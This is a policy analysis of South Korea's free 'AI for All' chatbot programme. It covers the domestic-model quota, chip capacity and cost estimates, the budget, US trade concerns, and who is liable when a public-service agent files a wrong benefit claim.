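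Electricity is also standardised, and anyone with a meter can check the voltage. The three AI for All services have to offer the same basic functions, but they run on different models, and the terms officials described in July set no minimum quality for answers. The services may also become less alike. A ministry official told An in September that 2027 GPU funding would probably depend on actual use, so the most popular service would get the most computing power.

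A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several could, usually because a second network, such as another set of water pipes, would waste money. AI for All has three operators because the government wanted to prevent a monopoly, according to Kim and Han, and all three will compete with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Every answer a chatbot gives takes computing time, although Democracy at Work argued that serving one more citizen costs a provider almost nothing. A utility doesn't have to be a monopoly, and PYMNTS compared the plan with broadband, which competing companies sell in many countries. Still, the usual reason for controlling a utility's price is that its customers have no other supplier, and South Koreans already have several chatbots to choose from.

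The plan most resembles a public utility in its price guarantee. The state limits what most utilities charge, and here it has set the price of the basic functions at zero. How long they will stay free is less clear. According to Kim Won-bae, an editorial writer at the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told a cabinet meeting before the call for bids that the service would be free through 2028, after which private companies would lead it. Some reports may have taken the 2028 date from the minister's remarks; the July terms did not include it.

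"Public option" describes the plan better than "utility". A public option is a state-backed service offered alongside commercial ones, so people can choose between them. It is a smaller commitment than a utility because nobody has to depend on it.

### The argument for guaranteeing access

The case for treating AI as a utility is that AI skill is becoming a basic competency, people who can't pay get less of it, and companies can withdraw their free versions, so the state should guarantee access.

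Korean officials support the first step by comparing AI with Hangul and arithmetic. PYMNTS also quoted Bae as calling AI for All "the calculator and computer of the AI era". The comparison with Hangul and arithmetic is an argument for teaching as much as for access, since children have to be taught both at school. AI for All doesn't require a course, unlike the programmes in Malta and Singapore, which require one before they hand out subscriptions. The calculator comparison is even weaker, because people usually buy their own calculators. The best reply to these objections is that people learn to use AI by using it, and it is hard to practise on a chatbot that stops after a few answers.

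The investor Luis Felipe Gutman told his followers that the gap between people who can and can't afford AI was one of the decade's defining inequalities, according to The Korea Times. In Korea, price seems to be only part of the problem. Democracy at Work cited a survey in which 59% of the population had used AI, but only 32% of "digitally vulnerable" people, such as older and low-income residents. ChatGPT and Gemini were already available to both groups for free, so much of the 27-point gap must come from other obstacles that removing usage caps would do little to address, such as not having a suitable device, not knowing how to start or not seeing the point.

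Price affects how good people's AI is more than whether they have any. The Daiwa Institute of Research (2026), a Japanese think tank, found in *エージェント化が迫る AI コストの二極化* that free and cheap chat was surviving while companies moved stronger models and automated work to expensive plans or charged for them by use. If that continues, people who can't pay will still have a chatbot, but a worse one than paying users have. A free Korean service would close that gap only if it were nearly as good as the paid foreign versions. Song reported that Bae made much the same point to the cabinet on 1 December, saying that a service no better than the free foreign ones would have no appeal.

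The same think tank's report, published on 15 June 2026, includes an example of withdrawal. The American company Anthropic began offering its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered it to stop, and the model was still unavailable when the report came out. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models, so the interruption did not last, but it showed that a foreign government can cut off a service that a foreign company wants to sell, which is the best argument for sovereign AI.

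This argument is weaker for AI for All in particular. The order concerned one very powerful model, and users could turn to other companies' chatbots. To insure against a wider cut-off, South Korea would need good models and the computers to run them, but it could have both without giving everyone unlimited free use. The Korean services also run on Nvidia chips, so they would still depend on an American company. Officials and Korean chip makers hope to change this. At the September kick-off meeting, the head of the Korean chip company FuriosaAI said it would do its utmost to have Korean chips produce 70% to 80% of the programme's tokens, but he gave no date (Han and Shin, 2026, *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year*).

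Someone could accept the first three steps and still reject the last one as it stands, because a state can guarantee access to a service without commissioning it. For example, many governments help poor people buy food without running farms.

### Helping people buy what already exists

Kim Won-bae made this objection before bidding opened. He proposed that the government help people access AI tools already on the market, give special support to vulnerable groups and public-service applications, and leave everyone else to choose among competing private services. He feared that if the government required free services for too long, companies would come to depend on subsidies and lose their reason to improve.

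One way to do this would be for the state to give people vouchers to spend on an AI service of their choice, so that companies would have to compete for customers. President Lee Jae-myung suggested similar coupons on 1 December, but his were meant to make the AI for All operators compete with one another. Kim's proposal covers the whole market, including the foreign services that most Korean users already prefer.

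Buying subscriptions for all 51 million people in South Korea would cost about $11.5 billion a year at retail prices. This assumes about $226 per person, a figure derived from The Next Web's estimate for Malta. At that price, the 2027 budget for AI for All, about $180 million, would buy subscriptions for around 800,000 people. The comparison is rough, because a government buying in bulk would pay less and the budget covers only part of the programme's costs. But it explains why Kim combined existing services with targeted help, since the government could afford vouchers for some people but hardly for everyone.

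With a targeted voucher, the state would have to decide who qualifies, and those people would have to find out about the offer and apply. The public-service agent is supposed to find people who miss out on benefits now, and many of them might miss out on the voucher too. A voucher would also not connect a chatbot to government systems, although the government could pay for that separately, as Kim suggested.

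If the aim is only to widen access, Kim's voucher proposal is probably the better use of a limited budget. It would concentrate the money on people who lack AI and let them use the best product available. The government's main reason to reject it is that much of the money could go to OpenAI and Google. Limiting the vouchers to Korean services would solve that problem but make them another form of industrial policy.

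### What the quota is for

The Next Web described the plan as "disguised as a public service," and Baruah called it industrial policy. Both were referring to the domestic-model quota.

Under the quota, at least 80% of model use in the free service goes to Korean models, so free use creates demand for them. Some of these models come from companies other than the service's operator, which gives business to developers with no mass-market app of their own. Upstage, for example, supplies models to SK Telecom's service and also belongs to KT's group, which includes the model developer NC AI and the chip maker Rebellions, according to An (2026), in *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에*.

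An operator could apply without a model of its own. Officials told An in July that such a company could meet the 50% requirement with other companies' qualifying models, and that doing so would also meet the 30% requirement. The quota therefore protects Korean models in general more than the operators' own.

AI for All also gave some companies a second chance. KT and Kakao had failed to reach the main round of the government's contest to develop independent foundation models, as Park reported in August, and both then applied to run AI for All. In July, four groups were competing for three places in the contest, whereas AI for All spreads demand among more companies. That makes the Korean industry less dependent on one or two winners, but it also sends some of the demand to developers the government had already passed over.

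The quota guarantees a share of a market whose size depends on users, though The Next Web wrote that it creates "a guaranteed market". If few people use the services, 80% of their model use will be worth little. The quota also does not work like a tariff or a ban, because South Koreans can still use ChatGPT as much as they like.

Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, wanted Korean platforms to accumulate data, and the government hopes this data will also improve the models. Lee told the cabinet on 1 December that he wanted the public to test AI for All and improve it together, just as he said fans had helped make the pop group BTS what it was. Officials told An that operators could use people's data to improve the services if users consented or the company removed identifying details.

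The Next Web was right about the plan's industrial aim but wrong to suggest that the government had hidden it. Bae told the operators in September that the core objective was to improve South Korea's basic AI capabilities, and he listed foundation models, chips and agents, according to Han and Shin. Korean reporters also wrote openly about the effect on the industry. Jang (2026) wrote in *해외 정부와 다르다*, on the technology site ZDNet Korea, that the plan was moving competition in the domestic AI market towards services.

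### The foreign fifth

The remaining 20% is a limit on foreign models, and the government would prefer operators to stay below it. Park (2026) reported in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로* that bids scored higher the more they relied on Korean models. Without a limit, an operator could take the state's GPUs, put its own name on the app and send most questions to a foreign model. Korean taxpayers would then be paying to strengthen the foreign companies the plan is supposed to make the country less dependent on.

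The strictness of the limit depends on how the ministry measures use. PYMNTS described the quota as a share of users' questions, which would let an operator send one question in five to a foreign model. Officials told An in July that they were considering counting output tokens instead. If a hard question takes ten times as many tokens as an ordinary one, and the operator sends only hard questions to a foreign model, it could send only about one question in 41. In a batch of 41 questions with one hard one, the foreign model would produce as much text as 10 ordinary answers and the Korean models would produce 40 ordinary answers, which puts the foreign share at exactly 20%.

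Neither the July nor the September question-and-answer session settled who pays for this share. Many of the leading American models run only on their owners' computers, so the state's GPUs cannot run them, and the owners charge the operator for each use. Each operator will also get 10 billion won directly in 2027 for running its system and working with partner companies, and might be able to spend some of it on these charges. Otherwise the operator would have to cover them itself, which would give it a financial reason to use a Korean model even for a question that a foreign one would answer better.

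### Are Korean models good enough?

The infant-industry argument is an old economic argument for helping a new industry. A young company may be unable to compete with established foreign rivals until it has gained experience. Temporary help makes sense if the company learns from the extra business, can eventually manage without support, and brings benefits worth more than the help cost.

There is little public evidence on how far Korean models trail foreign ones. Bae put the services at 90% of the performance of paid foreign versions. A day later, he said their quality would be on a par with global companies' services, according to The Korea Herald. He published no test results for either claim. Democracy at Work reported that the government was aiming for 95% of the leading models' performance, so 90% would fall short of the goal if both figures use the same measure.

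A model with 90 per cent of another's score can be much worse in practice. If a paid foreign model answers 90 out of 100 test questions correctly, a Korean model with 90 per cent of that score would answer 81 correctly and make 19 mistakes instead of 10. Someone checking a contract could notice the difference, though someone asking for a recipe might not.

Older comparisons don't show how good the three services are. Democracy at Work put Korean models at 7 billion to 32 billion parameters and compared a Naver model with OpenAI's GPT-4. But SK Telecom's main model for AI for All has 688 billion parameters, Naver is not taking part, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Parameter count also doesn't measure quality. There is no current, independent test of the three services against ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on both Korean-language tasks and hard reasoning.

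The people building the services do not expect their models alone to beat foreign chatbots. Bae wanted services "even better" than the foreign ones, but Kakao's vice-president for AI has conceded that they are unlikely to perform better for now. A KT executive told the same September meeting that general search and conversation would not be enough to attract users. They plan to offer things that foreign chatbots don't, such as government services, bookings inside KakaoTalk and current local information. Bae told the operators that the project would fail unless the services were clearly different from foreign AI.

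This strategy is sensible, but it weakens the case for the quota. A link to the government's certificate system would be just as useful in a service that ran on a foreign model. If the services succeed because they are convenient, the quota will have put Korean models in a popular product without showing that the models can compete. It would then be hard to tell whether the industry had matured by the time support ends.

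The rule on foreign models may also limit what Korean developers learn. Operators can send the hardest questions to foreign models, and Korean models are furthest behind on those questions. Korean developers would gain plenty of experience with everyday questions and much less with difficult ones. A stricter quota would fix that, but it would make answers worse now. Foreign companies will keep improving their models, so Korean models have to improve faster to catch up.

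### The American reaction

No American official or company appears to have complained publicly about the AI for All quota. But the US government has objected to an earlier Korean policy that was based on the same reasoning.

In May 2025 the science ministry limited a tender for GPUs and cloud services to Korean companies. The US Trade Representative added South Korea's purchasing policies for AI infrastructure to the complaints in its annual report on foreign trade barriers, published on 31 March 2026, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Q1 2026 U.S.-Korea Trade, Investment, and Diplomacy Ledger*. A ministry official defended the tender, saying national security required the country to secure its own models and infrastructure, according to The Asia Business Daily's *What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea's Digital Barriers*. The newspaper noted that a World Trade Organization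 agreement on government purchasing allows exceptions for national security, and that the ministry had not excluded foreign companies from its 2026 GPU purchases.

The national security defence would be harder to use for AI for All. A government can argue that it needs computers under its own control in an emergency, but it is less obvious why security requires a Korean model for everyday tasks such as writing a cover letter.

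South Korea also agreed in its trade deal with the United States that rules on network fees, online platforms and cross-border data would not put American companies at a disadvantage, as Jenny Lee (2025) reported in *South Korea commits to non-discrimination pledge on digital rules*. That promise does not obviously cover a condition attached to government support, but the political mood is unfavorable. In July 2026 a US House of Representatives committee called South Korea's regulatory practices discriminatory in a report prompted by its investigation of the online retailer Coupang, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Bilateral Trade Relations*. South Korea says it applies its laws equally.

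American companies also have reasons to stay quiet. They keep their existing Korean users, and Nvidia benefits from the programme because the ministry based its 2027 budget on leasing about 2,000 of the company's B200 chips. An objection would be more likely if AI for All began taking paying customers from OpenAI or Google, or if the government extended the quota to other services.

### Where the two aims meet and where they conflict

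The rules of AI for All make sense only if the government wants both to widen access and to support the country's AI companies. It would have no reason to care where the models came from if it wanted only access, and it could give the companies money directly, without requiring free basic use, if it wanted only to support them. Bae combined the two aims in July when, as Jeong reported, he said that infrastructure alone would not make South Korea an AI power and that everyone had to share in the benefits.

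For many users, the two aims work well together. A retiree who learns from the public-service agent that she qualifies for a heating subsidy benefits, and a Korean developer gains a user it would probably never have reached. Protection against losing access to foreign AI also depends on both aims, because guaranteed access is worth little without a Korean model good enough to take over.

The aims of serving users and supporting Korean industry conflict most clearly on hard questions, which a service designed only for its users would send to whichever model answers best. AI for All has to keep at least 80% of its use on Korean models, whatever the difference in quality. The terms officials have described set a numerical minimum for the use of Korean models but not for the quality of answers, so on this point the industrial aim takes priority.

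If GPU funding depends on usage from March 2027, an operator will gain more from an office worker who uses the service all day than from an elderly person who phones it once a month. This creates another conflict, because the case for calling AI a basic right applies more to the elderly person, who probably also costs more to reach. The ministry could correct this by paying operators extra for users who had never used AI before.

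The two aims also differ on whether government support should end. An infant industry is supposed to outgrow its support, and the government plans to withdraw it once the services have their own users and income. But people who rely on a utility need it to continue, including those who will never be profitable customers. According to Kim Won-bae, Lee warned Bae before bidding began that people used to a free service might stop using it when they had to pay, and suggested guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of access while charging for better features.

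## Whether "free and unlimited" can last

Reddit users and Korean reporters both mainly doubted whether unlimited use of AI for All could last. "Free and unlimited" means that users will pay nothing for the basic functions and will not be cut off after a certain number of questions, but the service will still cost money to supply.

The chip has to run the model's calculations again for every token, so producing a 500-token answer, a few paragraphs long, means running them 500 times. A television channel, by contrast, can add a viewer for almost nothing because the programme already exists.

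A government can keep a service free for as long as it is willing to pay for it. Promising unlimited use as well is riskier, because neither a price nor a cap limits how much people use.

### How many people the chips can serve

On 17 July, when the ministry planned to give each operator 256 B200 chips, Nam estimated in The Korea Times how many people those chips could serve. According to Nvidia's benchmark data, one B200 produces about 10,000 tokens a second running Llama 3.3, a medium-sized model with 70 billion parameters. At 50 tokens a second per user, one chip can serve 200 people at once, and 256 chips can serve about 51,000.

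Most users are not waiting for an answer at any given moment, so the number of daily users can be much higher. Nam assumed that each person asks four questions a day and gets 500 tokens in reply to each, or 2,000 tokens in all. He also assumed that demand at the busiest time is six times the daily average. As a formula, with 86,400 as the number of seconds in a day:

daily users = (chips × tokens per second per chip × 86,400) ÷ (tokens per user per day × peak factor)

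(256 × 10,000 × 86,400) ÷ (2,000 × 6) ≈ 18.4 million

The table applies the same formula to other cases, always with a peak factor of six. These are illustrations and not forecasts.

| Case | Chips | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per user per day | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam's estimate | 256 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 18.4 million |
| All the chips supplied in 2026 | 512 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 36.9 million |
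| The same chips, agent use | 512 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 3.7 million |
| Slower model, short chats | 512 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 7.4 million |
| Slower model, agent use | 512 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.7 million |

An agent uses more tokens than a chatbot because it works through a task in steps, such as looking up the rules for a benefit, checking them against the user's situation and filling in the form. The figure of 20,000 tokens a day is an assumption, but whatever the starting figure, if each person uses ten times as many tokens, the same computing capacity serves a tenth as many people.

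Model size also affects how many users each chip can serve. Nam warned that Korean models with more than 500 billion parameters could sharply reduce that number, and SK Telecom's A.X K2 is almost ten times the size of Llama 3.3. The table assumes that speed falls fivefold rather than tenfold, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.

Heavy users could also raise average use, so the same chips would serve fewer people. Nam pointed out that a free service without limits could attract people who now pay for AI and have a lot of work for it to do. Suppose 5% of users use 20,000 tokens a day and everyone else uses 2,000. That 5% would use about a third of the computing power, and the 512 chips would serve some 25 million people instead of 36.9 million. Long conversations also require computing power that the formula leaves out, since the model has to process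 what the user and the chatbot have already written.

Gong Jin-ho, who heads the ministry's AI policy planning division, said in September that about 2,000 B200s could serve around 10 million people a day, as Seo Hyo-bin (2026) reported in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*. That is 5,000 users per chip, compared with Nam's estimate of 72,000. Gong did not give his assumptions, but his figure fits the formula if each person uses about 29,000 tokens a day at Nam's speed, or about 5,800 on a model that runs at a fifth of that speed. The ministry may also be keeping a large reserve.

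Gong's ratio is probably safer to rely on. Officials have seen the operators' plans, and Gong was defending the budget as sufficient, so he had little reason to understate what it would buy. By his ratio, the 512 chips available at launch could serve only about 2.6 million people a day.

The operators hope for many more users than that, although they count monthly users. Their targets for the end of 2026 total 15 million people if nobody uses two services. By Gong's ratio, the state's chips couldn't handle the demand if more than about one in six of those people opened one of the services on the same day.

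However, the state's chips are only part of the supply. According to Nam, operators have to estimate their own user numbers and invest accordingly. A KT executive said in September that the company was preparing its system for as many as 20 million users, though he did not say how heavily they would use it. Any shortage of state chips could also be brief, because the 2027 budget is meant to pay for almost four times as many.

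### What the state will pay

The government proposed 250 billion won, about $180 million, for AI for All in 2027. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, broke down the sum at the September question-and-answer session that An published. About 170 billion won is for GPUs, based on the cost of leasing some 2,000 B200s. Another 30 billion is direct support, split equally among the operators. The remaining 50 billion is for expanding the range of AI agents, and some of it may also go to the operators' platforms.

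The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정* (Park Su-hyeong, 2026) reported that the science ministry's total was 81.5 billion won above the government's proposal and that AI for All would go ahead. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reported that the ministry's AI spending stayed at the proposed 9.4 trillion won. Neither article gives a final figure for AI for All, so the calculations below use the proposed 250 billion won, which probably did not change.

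The money comes to about 4,900 won ($3.50) for the year for each of South Korea's 51 million residents, or about 16,700 won ($12) for each of the 15 million users the operators are aiming for. If many people use more than one service and only 10 million different people take part, it rises to 25,000 won ($18) per person. SK Telecom hopes to double its monthly users to about 10 million in 2027, which would lower the amount per person.

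Company spending comes on top of all these sums, so they measure the state's contribution and not the full cost of the service.

The lease figures can also be used to estimate roughly what an answer costs. One chip costs about 85 million won a year, or $7 an hour. At Nam's speed, and allowing for chips bought for the busiest hour to be partly idle at other times, a 500-token answer costs about 0.8 won in chip rental, well under a tenth of a US cent. Democracy at Work was therefore nearly right that serving one more citizen costs almost nothing, if that citizen asks short questions. Someone who receives 20,000 tokens a day would cost about 12,000 won a year, or about 59,000 won on the slower model.

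South Korea can easily afford the present programme, because the 250 billion won is less than 3% of the ministry's AI budget. Seo reported that the ministry plans to spend 3.85 trillion won, about 15 times as much, on 10,000 next-generation Nvidia chips, mainly so that Korea can build models that compete with the world's best.

But the plan also aims to give every citizen a personal agent. If all 51 million residents used 20,000 tokens a day, the formula gives about 7,100 chips at Nam's speed, which would rent for about 600 billion won a year. With the slower model, it gives about 35,000 chips and 3 trillion won, 12 times the whole AI for All budget for 2027. Not everyone will use an agent every day, but the plan's goals are growing faster than its budget.

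The support also depends on several more budgets, because the government has spoken of five years and the December vote covers only 2027. That vote came at an unusually good time for public finances. Park Yun-ho (2026), in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과*, attributed the record rise in government spending to tax revenue from a boom in the chip industry. In July the newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported that the government had considered paying for AI for All from a new fund fed by the same boom. The Assembly approved the fund on 2 December but cut its planned spending from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won. AI for All will be harder to defend if the boom ends, whether or not it draws on the fund.

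A later parliament looking for savings could argue that AI for All duplicates other government services. Seo reported in November that the National Assembly Budget Office had listed it among several similar government AI services, including an "AI secretary" that the interior ministry runs with Naver and Kakao. The opposition was then trying to cancel the 2027 running costs of a separate government unit that develops AI services itself, but it was not asking to cancel AI for All.

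### More chips for the busiest service

Kim Kyung-man expected the ministry to start dividing the GPU budget by actual use around March 2027, which could favour operators with larger and more active subscriber bases.

Sharing chips by use would keep them from sitting idle at an unpopular service while users of a popular one waited. It also partly answers President Lee's complaint that a company on a fixed subsidy has no reason to try hard. But the supply of chips is fixed, so if use of all three services doubled, each operator would have the same share of the chips and twice as much work for them. Someone would then have to find more money or restrict use, and the plan does not settle who.

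The effect on the operators depends on how the ministry measures use. *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) describes KT's "token factory", a system that sends each task to a suitable Korean model and is meant to make token use at least 20% more efficient. If the ministry measured use in tokens, KT could receive fewer chips because it had saved computing power, while a competitor that gave needlessly long answers would appear to be used more.

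Counting active users would avoid that problem, but someone who tapped KT's AI button on a shopping site once out of curiosity would count as a user for the month. Counting completed tasks, such as certificates issued or benefit applications filed, would better reflect the programme's purpose. It would be harder to do fairly, because one application can take far more work than another.

Early differences between the operators may also grow. The top-ranked bidder started with twice as many chips as each of the others, although Kim Kyung-man said the bidders' scores were almost the same. If the extra chips make one service faster in its first months, more people may use it, and it will then qualify for more chips in the spring. Kim said he wanted the operators to cooperate and grow together, but allocating chips by use gives them a reason to compete.

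### Limits without a cap

Mobile phone companies often sell "unlimited" plans with a fair-use rule that lets them slow or stop unusually heavy use. Neither the ministry nor the operators appear to have published such a rule for AI for All by 6 December. Kim Dong-won's October article and his earlier preview, *국민 AI, 10월 예고편 나온다* (2026), describe in some detail what the three services are meant to do, but neither mentions a daily limit.

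Results from the closed trial do not seem to be public either, and a trial among staff cannot show whether there is enough capacity for millions of users. Yoon Hyun-sang, who plans SK Telecom's A-dot service, said in October that the company preferred to release quickly and improve the service as customers reacted. That may be a good way to develop features, but it means capacity will not be properly tested until the public is using the service.

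An operator short of chips could ration its service without announcing a cap. Replies could slow down at busy times, as users of Hong Kong's HKChat found. The operator could also shorten answers or send more questions to a smaller model. SK Telecom has released a 7-billion-parameter model alongside A.X K1, the 500-billion-parameter predecessor of its current model. Nam noted that smaller models respond faster and need fewer chips but may struggle with complex questions and public services.

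Users could then ask as many questions as they liked but get worse answers. The service would still be literally unlimited, and the July terms would not prevent this.

Kim Won-bae warned that if companies limit use because costs are rising, people will blame the government, which promised them a free national service. If the government responds by demanding more functions, he thought, it will be interfering in the companies' pricing and design. Quiet rationing is tempting because it would spare both sides that argument for a while.

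Replacing the word "unlimited" with a published allowance would be more honest. With a peak factor of six, the 2,000 chips in the 2027 budget could give every resident about 11 answers of 500 tokens a day at Nam's speed, or about two on the slower model. Since many residents would not use their allowance, the operators could offer the others much more. This would fit Lee's earlier idea of guaranteeing everyone a minimum and charging for better features.

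### If few people come

The best reply to the sceptics, which Nam made himself, is that demand may be modest at first. Most South Koreans who use generative AI already rely on foreign services, so the chips could be enough if people use the Korean services as a supplement. People satisfied with one chatbot have little reason to switch, and the foreign services will still have free versions.

Poor quality may also limit use of the service. Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of the Korean AI company 42Maru, said in August that Korean models were not yet good enough to compete with foreign ones, and that the important question was how much the operators could improve them by December. If he was right, many people will try AI for All once and go back to what they used before, which would disappoint the government but keep the computing bill low.

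This reply works for the first few months, but it is a poor defence of the promise because it depends on the services not becoming popular. The operators are aiming for millions of users, and the ministry intends to reward use. The people the programme is mainly meant to reach may also be expensive to serve. Nam pointed out that many of them are unfamiliar with AI, and that costs rise as conversations get longer.

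Whether the service can stay free and unlimited depends more on when agents arrive than on how many people sign up in December. Kakao plans only basic agent functions this year and expects to fully launch specialised agents, in areas such as finance, from 2027. SK Telecom will also open with only some of its agents. Demand may therefore look manageable in the early months because most users will be asking short questions. KT hopes for a 20% gain in efficiency, but that would offset only a small part of a tenfold rise in tokens per user.

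By then the operators are supposed to be earning money. Kim Dong-won reported in August that the ministry will let them develop sources of income as agents use more tokens, as long as this does not harm the service's public purpose. Kim Dong-hwan compared this to the early internet, before search advertising provided a way to pay for free services. Kim Won-bae was less hopeful, arguing that what companies learn from users does not automatically bring in enough to cover the cost of computing, and that agents cost even more.

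A free service also makes it harder to sell a paid one. Ko Byung-chul, a professor of computer engineering at Keimyung University, warned in December that public chatbots developed by the government could take business from private companies. Private companies, not the government, build and run AI for All. But they will be giving away a basic product they might otherwise charge for, and smaller Korean developers outside the programme will have to compete with free services.

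The free chatbot is the part of the promise most likely to last, because short answers cost little to provide and a government that has spent two years telling people AI is a basic right would find it embarrassing to start charging for them. Unlimited use of agents is much less likely to last. A company under pressure could keep the chatbot free and charge for its most expensive agents, such as one that phones a restaurant to ask about parking and a private room. Charging for help with a benefit application would be much harder to justify, since the state promised that help to everyone.

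## Who checks the service and answers for its mistakes

When a chatbot misdescribes a benefit, the user has a chance to notice. An agent can put the same mistake on an application form and submit it in the user's name, which Schwartz called "an entirely different class of failure" in TechRadar. The South Korean government has decided who will run AI for All and who will supply its chips, but not who pays when an agent gets a claim wrong or who will find out whether the services leave people better off.

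### Access and benefit

The September article by Haggard, a senior visiting fellow at the Korea Economic Institute of America, centered on the difference between having access to AI and benefiting from it. He argued that a government can provide access directly by choosing the operators, supplying the GPUs and opening the service. Whether people benefit depends on how AI affects their jobs and on what employers, lenders and public offices use it to decide about them. South Korea still had to build the capacity to evaluate those effects, and he thought cooperation with the United States would matter most in building that capacity.

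Haggard compared the plan with an August 2026 essay by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Zuckerberg saw concentrated control as the central risk in AI and wanted to give everyone a capable personal agent. Both he and the Korean government assume that wider access will spread the benefits. In Haggard's view, that holds only if companies develop AI safely, which requires people who can evaluate it.

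The distinction is useful, but a decision to provide access does not ensure that people will use it. Most of Malta's residents did not take up a free subscription. Much of what worried Haggard also lies outside AI for All. If a bank's scoring system turns down a loan applicant, or an employer's software rejects her CV, the free chatbot that helped her write the application is not at fault, and even a perfect evaluation of the three services would not cover either case. An evaluation could show whether the public-service agent finds benefits for people who were missing them, and whether it makes more mistakes for some groups, such as older people who use it by phone.

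The article's tie to the state-funded Korea Institute for International Economic Policy is a reason to treat Haggard's praise of the plan more cautiously than his criticism. The notice disclosing the tie uses the standard wording for organisations registered in the United States as agents of a foreign principal.

His most confident prediction was that South Korea would "almost certainly" deliver on time. The services still look likely to open on schedule despite the trial's late start, but they will offer less than the chatbot and public-service agent he described. Choi Hye-rim and Yoon Hong-jip (2026), in *전화·포털·카톡 'AI비서' 3사 승부*, reported that the services would be mainly chatbots this year. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), a state body that supports the programme, plans to add agents in 2027 that can book train tickets and find benefits. That gives the government some time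 to settle who is liable before agents act for large numbers of people.

### The money for safety

According to Haggard, South Korea's capacity to evaluate AI lies in the AI Safety Institute, a state body that opened in November 2024 and tests AI systems and researches their risks. The institute represents the country in an international network of similar institutes, leads a consortium of about two dozen companies and academic bodies, and runs a task force on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These jobs have little to do with checking whether an agent fills in a housing form correctly.

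The government's 2027 budget proposal raised the science ministry's AI spending by 84%, to 9.4 trillion won. It doubled funding for AI safety technology to 15.2 billion won, about 0.16% of the total. Haggard left the National Assembly to decide whether that share was right. The budget that passed kept the ministry's AI spending at about 9.4 trillion won, but that figure is too rounded to show whether the safety funding changed.

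*AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데* (Park Jong-jin, 2026) reports a broader count with a similar result, based on figures that Lee Ju-hee, a lawmaker from the president's party, obtained from the ministry. She found less than 30 billion won for AI safety and trust in 2027 and more than 6 trillion won for performance and infrastructure, 224 times as much.

Ratios like these exaggerate the problem somewhat, because chips are expensive and testing needs far fewer of them. But even without the 3.85 trillion won for next-generation chips, the share for safety technology rises only to about 0.27%. The budget line doesn't show how many people will test the AI for All agents, for how long, or whether they can delay a release, which would be more useful to know. None of the money is necessarily for AI for All.

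Haggard wanted the institute to have more money and political support, and to work more closely with American safety institutes. He also proposed a research hub to study economic disruption, alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and other risks. He thought South Korea could build on an AI hub in Seoul and its record of hosting international AI meetings. He also thought the research hub would support the country's claim to leadership when it chairs the G20 in 2028.

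In his best case, Korean companies would guide and finance the hub, with help from American companies and non-profit groups. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because the companies with the most money and interest in AI include those that run AI for All or supply its models. A hub under their guidance would find it awkward to publish a study showing that their agents made serious mistakes. Public money, or company money that an independent board controls, would be better.

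### A wrong claim in someone's name

Nik Kairinos, whose company sells AI testing, asked in TechRadar who answers when a publicly provided agent causes harm: the government that commissioned it, the company that built it, or both. He added that citizens will not have chosen their provider and often will not know which one they are using. In South Korea, people can choose among three operators, and each service will show its own name. But they may not know whose model handled a request, and that model's maker might also be liable.

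Suppose a woman who has lost her job asks an agent to apply for a housing benefit. She still earns a little from part-time work, but the agent leaves this income off the form. It shows her a summary and she taps to confirm. The benefits office overpays her by 150,000 won a month for six months, then discovers the mistake and asks for 900,000 won back.

The office will turn to her first, because the claim is in her name. She was never entitled to the money, so she will normally have to return it whoever made the mistake. Any penalty should depend on whether she meant to deceive the office. Her best defence would be a record showing that she had told the agent about the income.

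She could then bring a claim against the operator for breach of contract or negligence. She would have to show that it failed in its duty and that this caused her a loss. The 900,000 won hardly counts as a loss, since she should not have received it, but a penalty might. The operator's terms could also limit its liability for ordinary negligence, although Korean law on standard contracts does not let a company exclude liability for gross negligence.

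The woman would find it harder to claim against the model's maker. SK Telecom's service alone uses models from four developers, and she has no contract with the other three. She would have to prove that the mistake began in the model and not in the operator's form-filling software or a government database. South Korea's product liability law spares people from proving negligence, but lawmakers wrote it for manufactured goods, and it is doubtful whether it covers a model that runs on somebody else's computers. The operator could more easily recover money from the maker under their contract.

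A citizen's case against the state depends on where the mistake arose. The state has to compensate people for negligent, unlawful acts by officials and by private parties it has entrusted with public duties. An operator filling in a form for a citizen is arguably working for her rather than the benefits office, even though the ministry chose the operator and pays for its chips. She would have a stronger case if an official had ignored a correction or a government system had supplied the wrong income figure.

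The opposite mistake could cost her more. If the agent overstates her income and the office rejects the claim, she loses 900,000 won she was entitled to, unless the office can backdate the payments. She may never learn of the mistake, because a refusal looks much the same whether the figures were right or wrong.

Korean experts have described the same gap. Park Tae-woong, who heads the group on AI in public services at the National AI Strategy Committee, told a conference on 12 November that the agent's provider and the payment company should be the first to answer when an agent goes beyond a user's instructions. According to An, he said that no such arrangement exists yet. His proposal concerned transactions, but if it were applied to a benefit claim, which involves no payment company, the operator would be the first to answer. This seems the fairest starting point, since the operator holds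 the records, can fix the fault and can spread the cost over millions of users.

Park also said that a user's click to confirm should not release a company from responsibility. Yet human approval is one of the main safeguards companies use. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), in *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대*, reported a survey of 15 organisations that develop or use AI, which Kim Byung-pil of the university KAIST presented to the privacy regulator. The organisations generally required a person to approve payments, changes to personal data and other actions with serious effects. Eight said the rules were unclear about the status and responsibility of the parties involved, the most common answer, and seven said they were unclear about how much of a user's authority an AI could take over.

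The woman's approval protects her only if the screen shows the income figure and makes clear that it matters. If the screen shows only a cheerful summary and a large button, her approval mainly protects the operator.

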